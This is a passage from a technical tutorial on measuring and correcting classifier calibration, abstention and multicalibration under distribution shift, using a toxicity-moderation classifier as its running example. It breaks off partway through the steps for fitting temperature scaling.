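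The truthful measures also reward informative predictions as well as calibration. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the expected score depends only on how informative its predictions are and on the size of the test set. This is useful for choosing between models on the same data, but a moderator can't use the score to judge how far to trust a stated 92%. Scores from the 300 comments and the 10,000 also can't be compared, because the part due to random labels shrinks as the test set grows.

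The ranking guarantee covers only classifiers that are calibrated or nearly so. Lu and colleagues warn that it may fail when miscalibration is large compared with the differences in predictive quality. A classifier that is overconfident by 7 points at another site may well be such a case, so developers can't assume the guarantee holds there.

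## Scoring rules, ranking of errors and abstention

A classifier that gives every comment the same probability can be perfectly calibrated, so developers also need measures that give better scores to classifiers that tell comments apart. Scoring rules do this by comparing each predicted probability with the outcome. Other measures test whether wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than right ones. If they do, the software can avoid errors by leaving low-confidence cases to a human.

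### Brier score and log loss

Let p_i be the stated probability that comment i is toxic, and let y_i be 1 if it is toxic and 0 if it isn't. The two most common scoring rules are:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

log loss = −(1/N) Σ_i ln(probability given to the correct class)

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. If a classifier gives a comment an 80% probability of being toxic and the comment is toxic, its Brier score is 0.04 and its log loss is 0.22. If the comment is harmless, they are 0.64 and 1.61. With three or more classes, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the others) over all classes. Some papers use that version for two classes too, which doubles the score.

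Both rules are proper, which means that a classifier gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Suppose the true probability of toxicity is θ and the classifier states p. Its expected Brier score is:

θ(1 − p)² + (1 − θ)p² = (p − θ)² + θ(1 − θ)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and (p − θ)² is zero only when p = θ. The expected log loss, −θ ln p − (1 − θ) ln(1 − p), also has its minimum at p = θ.

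Some natural-looking scores are not proper. For example, the average absolute difference between p and y rewards exaggeration. If 70% of comments of a certain kind are toxic, stating 70% gives an expected difference of 0.42, but stating 100% lowers it to 0.30.

Log loss penalises confident errors far more than the Brier score does. A comment's Brier score can't exceed 1, but its log loss is 9.2 if the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.01%, and infinite if that probability is zero. A few mislabelled comments can therefore dominate the log loss, so the Brier score seems safer where annotators make mistakes or disagree.

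### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Suppose a classifier states only a few different probabilities. Group the comments by stated probability, and let n_b be the number of comments in group b, p_b their stated probability, o_b the share that are toxic, and o the share of all N comments that are toxic. The Brier score then splits into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

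reliability = Σ_b (n_b / N) · (p_b − o_b)²

resolution = Σ_b (n_b / N) · (o_b − o)²

uncertainty = o(1 − o)

Reliability should be low, despite its name, and is zero for a calibrated classifier. Resolution should be high, because it measures how well the classifier separates comments with different risks. Uncertainty depends only on the test set.

The table gives invented results for a toxicity classifier that outputs only three probability values. On each site, its accuracy and mean confidence match those of the running example, and 20% of the comments are toxic.

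| Stated probability of toxicity | Own site: comments | Own site: toxic | Another site: comments | Another site: toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7,500 | 375 (5%) | 2,400 | 120 (5%) |
| 25% | 1,000 | 275 (27.5%) | 800 | 200 (25%) |
| 95% | 1,500 | 1,350 (90%) | 800 | 480 (60%) |

| | Own site | Another site |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.0004 | 0.0245 |
| Resolution | 0.0909 | 0.0460 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
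| Brier score | 0.0695 | 0.1385 |

The Brier score doubles on the other site. About a third of the increase comes from worse calibration and the rest from lower resolution. Changing the stated 95% to 60% there would remove the calibration error, but the Brier score would still be 0.114. To get closer to 0.0695, the developers need a classifier that separates toxic from harmless comments better on that site.

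Most classifiers output a different probability for almost every comment, so developers have to bin similar probabilities. The three terms then add up only approximately, and sampling noise inflates the reliability term on small test sets, as it does ECE.

### Comparing sites with different class frequencies

The comparison above works because both sites have the same share of toxic comments. Suppose instead that 10% of comments are toxic on one site and 30% on another, and a constant classifier states exactly that share for every comment. It is perfectly calibrated and has zero resolution on both sites, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term:

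0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

The score more than doubles, although the classifier is equally uninformative at both sites. Log loss also rises, from 0.33 to 0.61. Raw scores are therefore not comparable between test sets with different class frequencies.

A skill score corrects for this by comparing the classifier with the constant forecast on the same data:

skill = 1 − (Brier score / uncertainty) = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

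A skill of 100% is perfect, 0% is equal to the constant forecast, and negative skill is worse than it. Suppose a classifier has a Brier score of 0.08 on the site with 10% toxic comments and 0.12 on the site with 30% (invented figures). Its skill is 11% on the first site and 43% on the second, even though its raw score is better on the first. In the three-probability example, skill falls from 57% on the original site to 13% on the new one.

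Skill can still vary with class frequency. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones on every site, and the developers recalibrate it perfectly on each. Its skill is 64% on a site where half the comments are toxic and 39% on one where a tenth are. Developers who only want to know whether calibration got worse can compare the reliability terms, which don't include the uncertainty of the test set.

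### Do wrong predictions have lower confidence?

If the software sends its least confident predictions to a human, the order of the confidences is what matters. Failure-detection AUROC evaluates this order. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random confidences give 50%, and 100% means every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one.

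This measure does not account for the number of errors, so a classifier can improve its score by making more errors that are easy to spot. Suppose a classifier makes 640 errors on the 4,000 comments from the other site and has a failure-detection AUROC of 80%. A new version makes the same errors plus 100 new ones with confidence barely above 50%. Its AUROC rises to about 83%, while its accuracy falls from 84% to 81.5% (invented figures).

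In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested confidence methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate confidence, ranked errors better than a method that averages several predictions, each made with random parts of the classifier switched off. But the averaging method made the classifier more accurate, and it did better on a measure that combines accuracy and ranking.

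Rounding can also damage the ranking. Jaeger and colleagues found that, in one vision transformer, 32-bit arithmetic, the usual precision, rounded confidence to exactly 100% for 82% of CIFAR-10 images. This left those predictions tied, and the failure-detection AUROC was 86%, compared with 95% using 64-bit arithmetic. They recommend using 64-bit numbers or applying temperature scaling before the softmax.

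### The risk-coverage curve

A selective classifier can decline to answer. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. In the earlier comparison of classifiers A and B, both 84% accurate on the other site, a 95% threshold gave A 60% coverage and 10% selective risk, and gave B 30% coverage and 4% selective risk. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold, so the developers can compare A and B at equal coverage even if the two classifiers' confidences are on different scales.

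Researchers often summarize the risk-coverage curve by the area under it (AURC). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that AURC is the average selective risk over evenly spaced coverages. AURC estimates the error rate on answered inputs if someone picks the coverage at random.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. If the most confident prediction is wrong, the selective risk starts at 100% and falls only slowly as coverage increases. They want a measure to improve whenever accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same, but AURC does not always do so.

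The table shows the problem with two invented classifiers that make ten predictions each, ranked from most to least confident.

| | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the wrong predictions | 1 and 10 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Failure-detection AUROC | 50% | 43% |
| AURC (lower is better) | 30% | 26% |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 11% | 18% |

C is more accurate and ranks its errors better, but D has the better AURC. In the last row, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which Traub and colleagues propose as a replacement, puts C ahead. It divides the number of errors among answered inputs by the number of all inputs, not only the answered ones. For classifier A, this generalized risk is 240 out of 4,000, or 6%. AUGRC averages it over all coverages, and for large test sets it depends only on accuracy and failure-detection AUROC:

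AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · accuracy · (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

With 84% accuracy and a failure-detection AUROC of 80%, the AUGRC is 4.0%. If the developers picked the coverage at random, the software would on average act on a wrong prediction for 4% of all comments. Random confidence scores would give an AUGRC of 8%, and a perfect ranking would give 1.3%.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of computing confidence on six datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, one method had a better AURC than another despite lower accuracy and a worse ranking of errors, because the other method made a few errors at very high confidence. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. A few annotation mistakes could also determine which toxicity classifier has the better AURC.

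These results show that the choice of measure matters, but they don't show that using AUGRC leads to fewer errors in deployment. A team that acts only on the most confident 5% of predictions may want to give extra weight to errors among those predictions. If a team has already chosen its coverage, it can compare selective risk at that coverage and doesn't need an area under a curve.

### Temperature scaling and the order of confidences

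With two classes, confidence after temperature scaling depends only on Δ, the difference between the larger and the smaller logit, and on the temperature T:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

For any fixed T, a larger Δ gives a higher confidence. Suppose Δ is 1 for one comment and 3 for another. Raising T from 1 to 2 lowers their confidences from 73% and 95% to 62% and 82%, but doesn't change their order. Temperature scaling can therefore fix the calibration of a toxicity classifier without changing its failure-detection AUROC or its risk-coverage curve. The developers would need a new threshold to keep the same coverage, and the software would then act on the same comments and make the same errors.

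With three or more classes, changing the temperature T can change how inputs rank by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives an example with two inputs whose logits are (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). At T = 1, their confidences are 57.6% and 51.2%. At T = 3, they are 41.1% and 42.8%, so the second input ranks higher. The first input has two classes moderately below the top one, and both gain probability at the higher temperature. The second has one class close to the top and one far below, and the higher temperature mainly raises the probability of the distant class, which starts very low.

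Temperature scaling changes which of two inputs has higher confidence whenever their crossing point lies between 1 and the fitted temperature. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures, but that doesn't show that few pairs cross in this range. Their experiments on CIFAR-100 are better evidence, because temperature scaling lowered the ECE of three networks but hardly changed how well they ranked errors. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking most, because it combines different predictions for each image instead of rescaling one.

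### Abstention on shifted data

Rabanser and Papernot compare a classifier with an ideal one to see how well abstention could work. The ideal classifier has the same overall accuracy but answers all the inputs it gets right before any it gets wrong. If that accuracy is 84%, the ideal classifier makes no errors up to 84% coverage, and at 90% coverage its accuracy on answered inputs is 84/90, or 93.3%. Classifier A is 90% accurate at 60% coverage, which is 10 percentage points below the ideal.

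They found that this gap grew as they applied stronger corruptions to CIFAR-10 images. Tests on images from the new hospital in Camelyon17 also suggested that shift contributes to the gap. But the gap can grow because accuracy falls, even if the ranking is no worse. If confidences were random, for example, a classifier with 92% accuracy would fall 8 points short of the ideal at 50% coverage, and one with 84% accuracy would fall 16 points short. Developers should therefore also check whether failure-detection AUROC has fallen.

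Jaeger and colleagues measured AURC, the average error rate on answered inputs, for small convolutional networks using ordinary softmax confidence. It rose from 1.0% to 14.3% on Camelyon17, from 0.8% to 17.5% on unseen subtypes from BREEDS, and from 0.6% to 9.3% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but only from 6.2% to 7.0% on iWildCam. Under the first three shifts, abstention left many more errors than it did on familiar data, though the increases combine lower accuracy with any change in how well confidence ranked errors.

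### Abstention across groups

Abstention can also widen gaps between groups. Rabanser and Papernot warn that a selective classifier may abstain much more often for some groups than for others, and cite an earlier study of the problem, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* by Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021).

The gap can widen even if the software answers equally often for every group. On the classifier's own site, the error rate is 22% for the 300 comments that mention the small religious group and 7.6% for the rest. Suppose the developers let the software act on only the more confident half of the comments in each set, with these invented results:

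| | Mentions the group | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on all comments | 22% | 7.6% |
| Comments acted on | 150 | 4,850 |
| Error rate on these | 18% | 2% |

The error rate over all the comments the software acts on has fallen from 8% to 2.5%. But the gap in error rates between comments about the group and other comments has grown from 14.4 to 16 points, and comments about the group are now nine times as likely as others to get a wrong decision, up from three times.

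This happens because confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones well for most comments but poorly for comments about the group. The classifier may have learned to treat the group's name as a strong sign of toxicity, which would make its wrong predictions about the group confident too. If these were generally more confident than its correct predictions about the group, failure-detection AUROC within the group would be below 50%, and raising the confidence threshold would tend to increase the group's error rate.

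Developers should therefore report coverage and selective risk for each group, and check what happens to the comments the software leaves to a human. If those comments wait two days for a moderator, a group with low coverage gets slower decisions, even if the decisions are more accurate. Rabanser and Papernot also warn that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it doesn't want to serve.

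### Inputs that belong to no known class

When an input belongs to none of the known classes, the best a classifier can do is signal that the input is unusual. Researchers measure this ability with detection AUROC, the probability that a random input from a known class gets higher confidence than a random input from an unknown one. Many detection methods replace softmax confidence with another score, such as the largest logit or how close the input is to the training data in the network's internal features.

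Jaeger and colleagues argue that researchers should test out-of-distribution detection and failure prediction together, because most papers on either aim to prevent a classifier's errors from going unnoticed. A detection test rewards a method for separating new inputs from familiar ones, whether or not the classifier is right about them. Separating inputs this way can be a poor substitute for finding errors when the new inputs have valid labels.

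In the running example, a detector that perfectly separates the 4,000 comments from the other site from the 10,000 on the original site has a detection AUROC of 100%, but it is a poor guide to which comments are misclassified. If the software sends every comment from the other site to a human, it catches the 640 errors there but also sends 3,360 comments that were classified correctly. It misses all 800 errors on the original site, which are more than half of the total.

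Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from both fields on in-domain data, corrupted images, unseen subtypes and new classes. Softmax confidence, sometimes averaged over several predictions, was best or close to best on everything except new classes. Detection methods did better mainly on new classes that looked very different from the known ones. For example, with a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a distance-based score had an AURC of 18.5% when the new classes came from another image collection, compared with 20.8% for softmax confidence. On unseen BREEDS subtypes, the distance-based score did worse, at 15.9% compared with 10.5%.

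Even this study doesn't fully combine the two tasks, because when it tests on new classes, it leaves the classifier's errors on known classes out of the score to keep the focus on the new inputs. A developer who expects both kinds of failure could build one test set with known and new classes in realistic proportions, and count every answer to an input from a new class as an error. The study also recommended AURC as the main measure, but three of its four authors later criticised AURC in the paper that proposed AUGRC.

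### Prediction sets

Instead of abstaining, a classifier can name several possible classes. Conformal prediction builds such sets so that they contain the correct class at a chosen rate, such as 80%. A common version works as follows:

1. For each class and input, compute a score that is higher when the class looks less plausible, such as the highest logit among the other classes minus the class's own logit.
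2. Compute the score of the correct class for each of, say, 1,000 labelled examples.
3. Sort the 1,000 scores and use the 801st smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new input, include every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled examples, the sets contain the correct class at least 80% of the time on average. Researchers also call this rate coverage, but it is different from the share of inputs a selective classifier answers. They report the average set size as well, because a set that lists every class always contains the correct one but doesn't narrow down the options.

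The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, changed the appearance of CIFAR-10 images and added noise. The table compares thresholds fitted on the original images with thresholds fitted on labelled images changed in the same way as the test images. The target coverage was 80%, and each figure is an average over five runs.

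| Noise strength | Original images: coverage | Original images: set size | Changed images: coverage | Changed images: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.9% | 0.91 | 80.2% | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 51.5% | 0.86 | 79.8% | 2.34 |
| 1.5 | 30.0% | 0.83 | 80.0% | 5.06 |

With thresholds from the original images, coverage fell to 30%, but the prediction sets did not get larger. Their average size was below one because some were empty. A user who saw only the sets would not know that most of them were wrong. At the highest noise strength, the sets had to include about five of the ten classes to reach the target coverage.

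Siahkali and colleagues also tried fitting the threshold on changed images without labels. They used the classifier's own predictions as labels where it was fairly certain and random labels where it wasn't. The random labels raise the threshold, which makes the sets larger. Coverage was 90.1%, 90.9% and 78.4% at the three noise strengths. This was much closer to the target at the two higher strengths, but the sets were larger than necessary at the two lower ones. The shifts were all synthetic, so the method might do better or worse on data from a new source.

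Even without shift, the guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. On the toxicity classifier's own site, 90% of all sets could contain the correct label even if only 60% of the sets for comments about the religious group did. Those comments are 3% of the total, so 90.9% coverage on the rest would be enough to reach 90% overall.

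## Checking calibration in each domain and group

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 comments about politics and 1,000 about sport as "toxic", each with 80% confidence. It is right on 900 of the politics comments and 700 of the sport comments. Overall, it is right on 1,600 of the 2,000, or 80%, so its pooled calibration error at this confidence is zero. But it is underconfident by 10 percentage points on politics and overconfident by 10 on sport.

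Pooled calibration can fail when the mix of topics changes, as with the political arguments and jokes in the first section. A classifier that is calibrated on each topic separately stays calibrated when only the proportions change. Wald and colleagues make the same point about domains. Calibration on each group doesn't protect against changes within a group or against groups the developers haven't tested.

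### Multicalibration

Calibration within groups requires the usual condition to hold in every group g and at every stated probability v:

P(toxic | stated probability = v, group = g) = v

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) calls a classifier multicalibrated if it approximately meets this condition for every group in a collection. The groups can overlap, and they don't have to be based on sensitive attributes. Any rule that picks out inputs can define one, such as "mentions a religion and is longer than 100 words". The definition allows a gap of up to α at each stated probability, and it exempts a share α of each group because some probabilities will be assigned to too few members to check.

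The rule that defines a group can't use the label. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, point out that a classifier is miscalibrated on the group of inputs it gets wrong, so without some restriction on the groups, almost no classifier would pass.

A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, only requires the mean predicted probability in each group to match the share of toxic comments there. This is sometimes enough. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) train a second classifier to estimate which known domain each input comes from, and use its output to adjust the threshold for prediction sets. They prove that the sets keep their target coverage under unknown mixtures of those domains if the second classifier is multiaccurate and they average its output over the whole test set.

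### The correction algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that makes a classifier multicalibrated. Leaving out some technical details, it works as follows:

1. Start with the classifier's probabilities, or with 50% for every input.
2. Divide the range from 0% to 100% into narrow bins.
3. Take one group and one bin, and find the group's members in that bin. Skip them if there are too few.
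4. Compare their mean stated probability with the share that are toxic.
5. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to each of these probabilities, keeping them between 0% and 100%.
6. Repeat for all groups and bins until a full pass changes nothing, then replace each probability with the mean of its bin.

Overlapping groups may need several passes. In an invented example, a classifier gives each of 300 comments an 80% probability of being toxic, and the groups are comments about politics and long comments.

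| 100 comments each | Actually toxic | Start | Correct politics | Correct long | Correct politics again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, politics | 50% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Short, politics | 70% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Long, other topics | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The first correction uses the average for all political comments, 60%. This moves the long political comments into a different bin from the other long ones, so the second correction can treat them separately. The third then fixes the short political comments.

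Moving the predictions for m comments by δ to match their true average lowers the sum of squared errors by mδ². In the table, the sum falls from 10 to 2, then 1, then 0. It can't fall below zero, and each correction lowers it by at least a fixed amount, so the algorithm must stop. For the same reason, multicalibration need not increase the expected loss, provided developers accept a more complex model, as *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes.

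To use the result on new comments, the developers have to save the list of corrections and apply them in the same order. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) points out that the original pseudocode doesn't produce this list.

With real data, the algorithm can also overfit, because each correction determines which sets of comments it checks next, and it reuses the same labels for every check. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by giving the algorithm an observed frequency only when its current estimate is clearly wrong, and by adding random noise to the results of its checks.

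### When correction beats ordinary training

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They compared the results with those of ordinary training on all the data and of isotonic regression, which adjusts the stated probabilities with the same rising step function for every group. The table shows the highest smooth ECE of any group, in percentage points. MEPS contains tabular health-care data, and the Amazon task is to classify product reviews as positive or negative.

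| Model and dataset | Ordinary training | Algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network, MEPS | 8.6 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| Naive Bayes, MEPS | 28.7 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| DistilBERT, CivilComments | 6.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| ResNet-56, Amazon reviews | 9.4 | 4.7 | 7.8 |

On tabular data, models that were already well calibrated overall gained little. The main exception was HMDA, a mortgage dataset, where the highest group error fell by 3 to 7 points. Poorly calibrated models such as naive Bayes gained much more, but isotonic regression often did nearly as well. On image and language data, the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced the highest group error in five of six experiments.

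On MEPS, all six kinds of model had the same corrected error, 10.4, and the same accuracy, probably because the selected settings used all the training data for correction and none for the original model. This lowered the neural network's accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%.

The most relevant result for the toxicity classifier is the one on CivilComments, where DistilBERT, a small language model, had its lowest group error after isotonic regression, which used no information about groups. This is a reason for developers to try an ordinary method first and check the groups afterwards. However, a single recalibration curve for all topics can't correct the opening example, where the same predicted probability of 80% is too low for politics and too high for sport.

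### The cost in labelled data

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that their algorithm works with a number of labelled examples that grows roughly as:

1 / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5)

Here α is the tolerated error, which also sets the width of the bins, and γ is the share of the data in the smallest group. Halving α multiplies the bound by 45, and halving γ multiplies it by 2.8. These are worst-case guarantees, so real datasets may need far fewer examples. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) reports that, for a definition that averages the gaps over all bins, the best possible rate is about 1/α³, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

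Labels held out for correction are not available for training. With a neural network on HMDA, Hansen and colleagues got the lowest group error by holding out 40% of the training data, but accuracy was about 2 points below its highest value, which they got by holding out 10%. Reusing the training data for correction usually didn't help or made results worse, and on a credit dataset it raised the highest group error of many models by 5 to 10 points.

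The algorithms also need careful tuning, and the best settings varied by dataset and model. Hansen and colleagues included only groups that made up more than 0.5% of the data, because the algorithms tend to overfit smaller ones. The religious group in the running example makes up 3% of the data, so it would qualify.

Weak labels, which carry less information than a clean label for each example, might reduce labeling costs. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) found that correction with weak labels can improve classifiers trained on clean labels.

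### Multicalibration at Meta

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. Developers list features, such as a user's age and country, instead of defining every group. The method trains an ensemble of decision trees on those features and the classifier's prediction, then uses the ensemble to correct that prediction. It repeats this with the corrected prediction as input until log loss on held-out data stops improving. If the first round makes log loss worse, the method leaves the classifier unchanged.

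In live tests, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling, which fits a single logistic curve to the scores, on 24 of 27 models. On more than 120 other production models, it improved log loss for 88.7% and ECE for 86.0%. These are Meta's own figures, and they don't measure calibration within groups, although the researchers report that MCGrad improved this on public datasets. Some of the gain in log loss may come from the trees finding useful patterns that the original model missed. Even so, the results show that MCGrad can run at scale and usually doesn't harm overall performance.

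Globus-Harris and Livni Navon later proved that this kind of method can achieve multicalibration for every group in a collection if the trees are flexible enough and the developers round the final probabilities into bins. They add that the method doesn't necessarily need less data than the older algorithms, because more flexible trees need more data.

Tax and colleagues also use a measure that takes account of group size. In each group, they sort the predictions by stated probability and find the run of consecutive predictions with the largest total difference between labels and probabilities. They divide that total by the group's size, and then by the standard deviation σ that chance would give the group's average label if the probabilities were right:

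σ = (1/n) · √(Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i))

A calibrated classifier scores about 1.6 on average in a large group. In the running example, the score for confidence is at least 3.9 on all 10,000 comments, where the classifier is overconfident by 1 percentage point, and at least 8.9 on the 300 comments about the religious group, where it is overconfident by 14 points. The score measures the strength of the evidence of miscalibration, so it grows with sample size even if the miscalibration stays the same. Developers should also report the gap in percentage points.

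### Grouping loss

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on a group and still give very different members the same prediction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a group in which half the members are certain to have the outcome and half are certain not to. A classifier that predicts a 50% chance for everyone is calibrated on the group, even if a simple rule could separate the halves.

Grouping loss measures this. Let f(x) be the stated probability, p(x) the true one, and m(x) the average true probability among all inputs with the same stated probability as x. Then:

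E[(f(x) − p(x))²] = E[(f(x) − m(x))²] + E[(m(x) − p(x))²]

The first term on the right is squared calibration error and the second is grouping loss. In the 50% example, the calibration error is zero and the grouping loss is 0.25. In the politics and sport example, the calibration error is again zero and the grouping loss is at least 0.01, the square of 10 percentage points.

Nobody can observe p(x), because each comment has one label. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2023), in *Beyond calibration*, therefore estimate a lower bound:

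1. Sort labelled examples into bins by stated probability.
2. On one half of the examples, use a decision tree to divide each bin into regions of the network's internal feature space where the outcome rates differ.
3. On the other half, measure the outcome rate in each region.
4. Compute the variance between regions, and subtract the part due to sampling noise and to different stated probabilities sharing a bin.

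Suppose the tree separates politics from sport, and the second half has 100 comments on each, of which 90 and 70 are toxic. The raw variance is 0.01, and subtracting the sampling noise leaves about 0.009. This estimate leaves out differences within a region, so the true grouping loss may be larger. The tree can also miss a group if the network's features don't distinguish it. But unlike a check of named groups, this method can reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for.

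### Calibration across many domains

Wald and colleagues argue that calibration on each of several training domains can help a classifier perform well on new ones. Suppose that among patients to whom a classifier gives a 90% probability of illness, 85% are ill at one hospital and 95% at another. The features that produce this prediction are then related to illness differently at the two hospitals, and the relationship may differ again at a third. If 90% are ill at both, the classifier is more likely to rely on features whose relationship to illness is stable across hospitals.

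Their proof for classification makes the strong assumptions of a linear classifier, normally distributed features within each class, and unlimited data. The domain may change the misleading features but can't directly change the label. There must also be more than twice as many training domains as misleading features, and the domains must differ enough from one another. Under these conditions, a classifier calibrated on every training domain gives the misleading features zero weight. The standard Camelyon17 split has three training hospitals, so the theorem would cover at most one misleading feature.

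A constant prediction can also be calibrated across domains, so Wald and colleagues combine calibration with accuracy. In one method, they retrain a network's top layers with an added penalty for calibration error in each training domain. They also try two forms of isotonic regression, one fitted on data pooled from all domains and one that minimises the squared error in the worst domain. The table shows the methods' accuracies, averaged over four runs, for networks that first had ordinary training.

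| Dataset | Original | Pooled isotonic | Worst-domain isotonic | Calibration penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, worst unseen region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Camelyon17, unseen hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| CivilComments, across groups | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

The improvement on FMoW is large compared with the variation between runs. On Camelyon17, the original accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points, so the 9-point gain could be due to chance. The CivilComments figures are harder to interpret because the paper describes them as average group accuracy in one place and worst-case performance in another. Wald and colleagues also changed the standard data splits to get validation data from several domains, so their figures aren't directly comparable with other WILDS results.

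The results for isotonic regression support the theory less well than they seem to. On a two-class task, isotonic regression never reverses the order of two predictions, so it can change accuracy only by moving the threshold between "not toxic" and "toxic". It can't make a network stop using a misleading feature. Yet pooled isotonic regression accounts for 13 of the 17 points gained on CivilComments, so most of that gain probably comes from a better threshold.

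Better evidence comes from 300 models trained on Colored MNIST, where average ECE on the training domains correlated at −0.92 with accuracy on the new domain. But that dataset has only one misleading feature, colour. Wald and colleagues regard their theory as motivation for the method rather than a full justification, and expect it to fail in some cases.

Comment moderation may be one of them, because websites have different rules. If one site allows swearing and another forbids it, the domain changes the label directly. A classifier whose only input is the text might have to ignore swearing to be calibrated on both sites, even though swearing is a useful sign of toxicity on the second.

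### The conflict with equal error rates

Calibration within groups can conflict with another common idea of fairness, that a classifier should make each kind of error equally often in every group. In the invented example below, a classifier gives every comment a toxicity probability of either 10% or 80%, and both values exactly match the actual share of toxic comments about each of two religious groups. The second group attracts more abuse. The software deletes every comment given a probability of 80%.

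| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Comments at 10% / at 80% | 800 / 200 | 500 / 500 |
| Toxic comments | 240 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 |
| Harmless comments deleted | 40 of 760 (5%) | 100 of 550 (18%) |
| Toxic comments missed | 80 of 240 (33%) | 50 of 450 (11%) |

A harmless comment about the second group is more than three times as likely to be deleted, although the probabilities are equally accurate for both groups. To equalise the false-positive rates, the software could delete only a random 29% of the comments about the second group that it gives an 80% probability of being toxic. It would then miss 74% of the toxic comments about that group.

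Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2017), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version of this conflict. Let π be the share of toxic comments in a group, s₁ the mean stated probability for its toxic comments and s₀ the mean for its harmless ones. If the classifier is calibrated, its mean stated probability over the whole group is π, so:

π · s₁ + (1 − π) · s₀ = π

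s₀ = (1 − s₁) · π / (1 − π)

If two groups have the same s₁ but different π, their s₀ can be equal only if s₁ is 100%, which requires perfect predictions. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that a calibrated classifier can still equalise one of the two error rates, but only by withholding information for some inputs, much like the random deletions above.

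Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal error rates don't necessarily indicate discrimination. In their example, a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The forecasts match how often it rained in each city, but the error on dry days is larger in the first city, where the forecast was 80%, than in the second, where it was 20%. The researchers accept that a society may still want to correct for past discrimination, and that calibration can't reveal bias in the data. If moderators wrongly label harmless comments about a religious group as toxic, a classifier that repeats their mistake can match the labels perfectly.

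For each domain and group, evaluators should therefore report the number of comments, the share that are toxic, the signed gap, ECE with its noise floor, and both error rates at the threshold in use. Worst-group accuracy can't replace these, which is why Yang and colleagues included ECE among their measures. Evaluators should also have a sample from each group relabelled, to check whether a higher toxic share comes from the comments themselves or from how moderators labelled them. If a site then wants to equalise an error rate across groups, it can change its decisions without changing the probabilities. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) gives an algorithm for this that also works when groups overlap.

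## Recalibrating a classifier and testing whether the repair survives shift

The toxicity classifier is overconfident by 1 point on its own site, 7 points on the other site and 14 points on comments about the religious group. Its developers can try to correct this after training by adjusting the probabilities it outputs, without changing the network. They normally learn the adjustment from labelled comments from the original site, so it may be too weak for the other two populations.

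### Temperature scaling

The usual method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues found to work well on data that resemble the training data. It has one parameter, the temperature T:

probability of class k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The developers fit it as follows:

1. Run the trained classifier on the calibration split and save the logits and the correct labels.
2. Pick a value of T, divide all the logits by it, and apply the softmax.
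3. Compute the log loss of the resulting probabilities.
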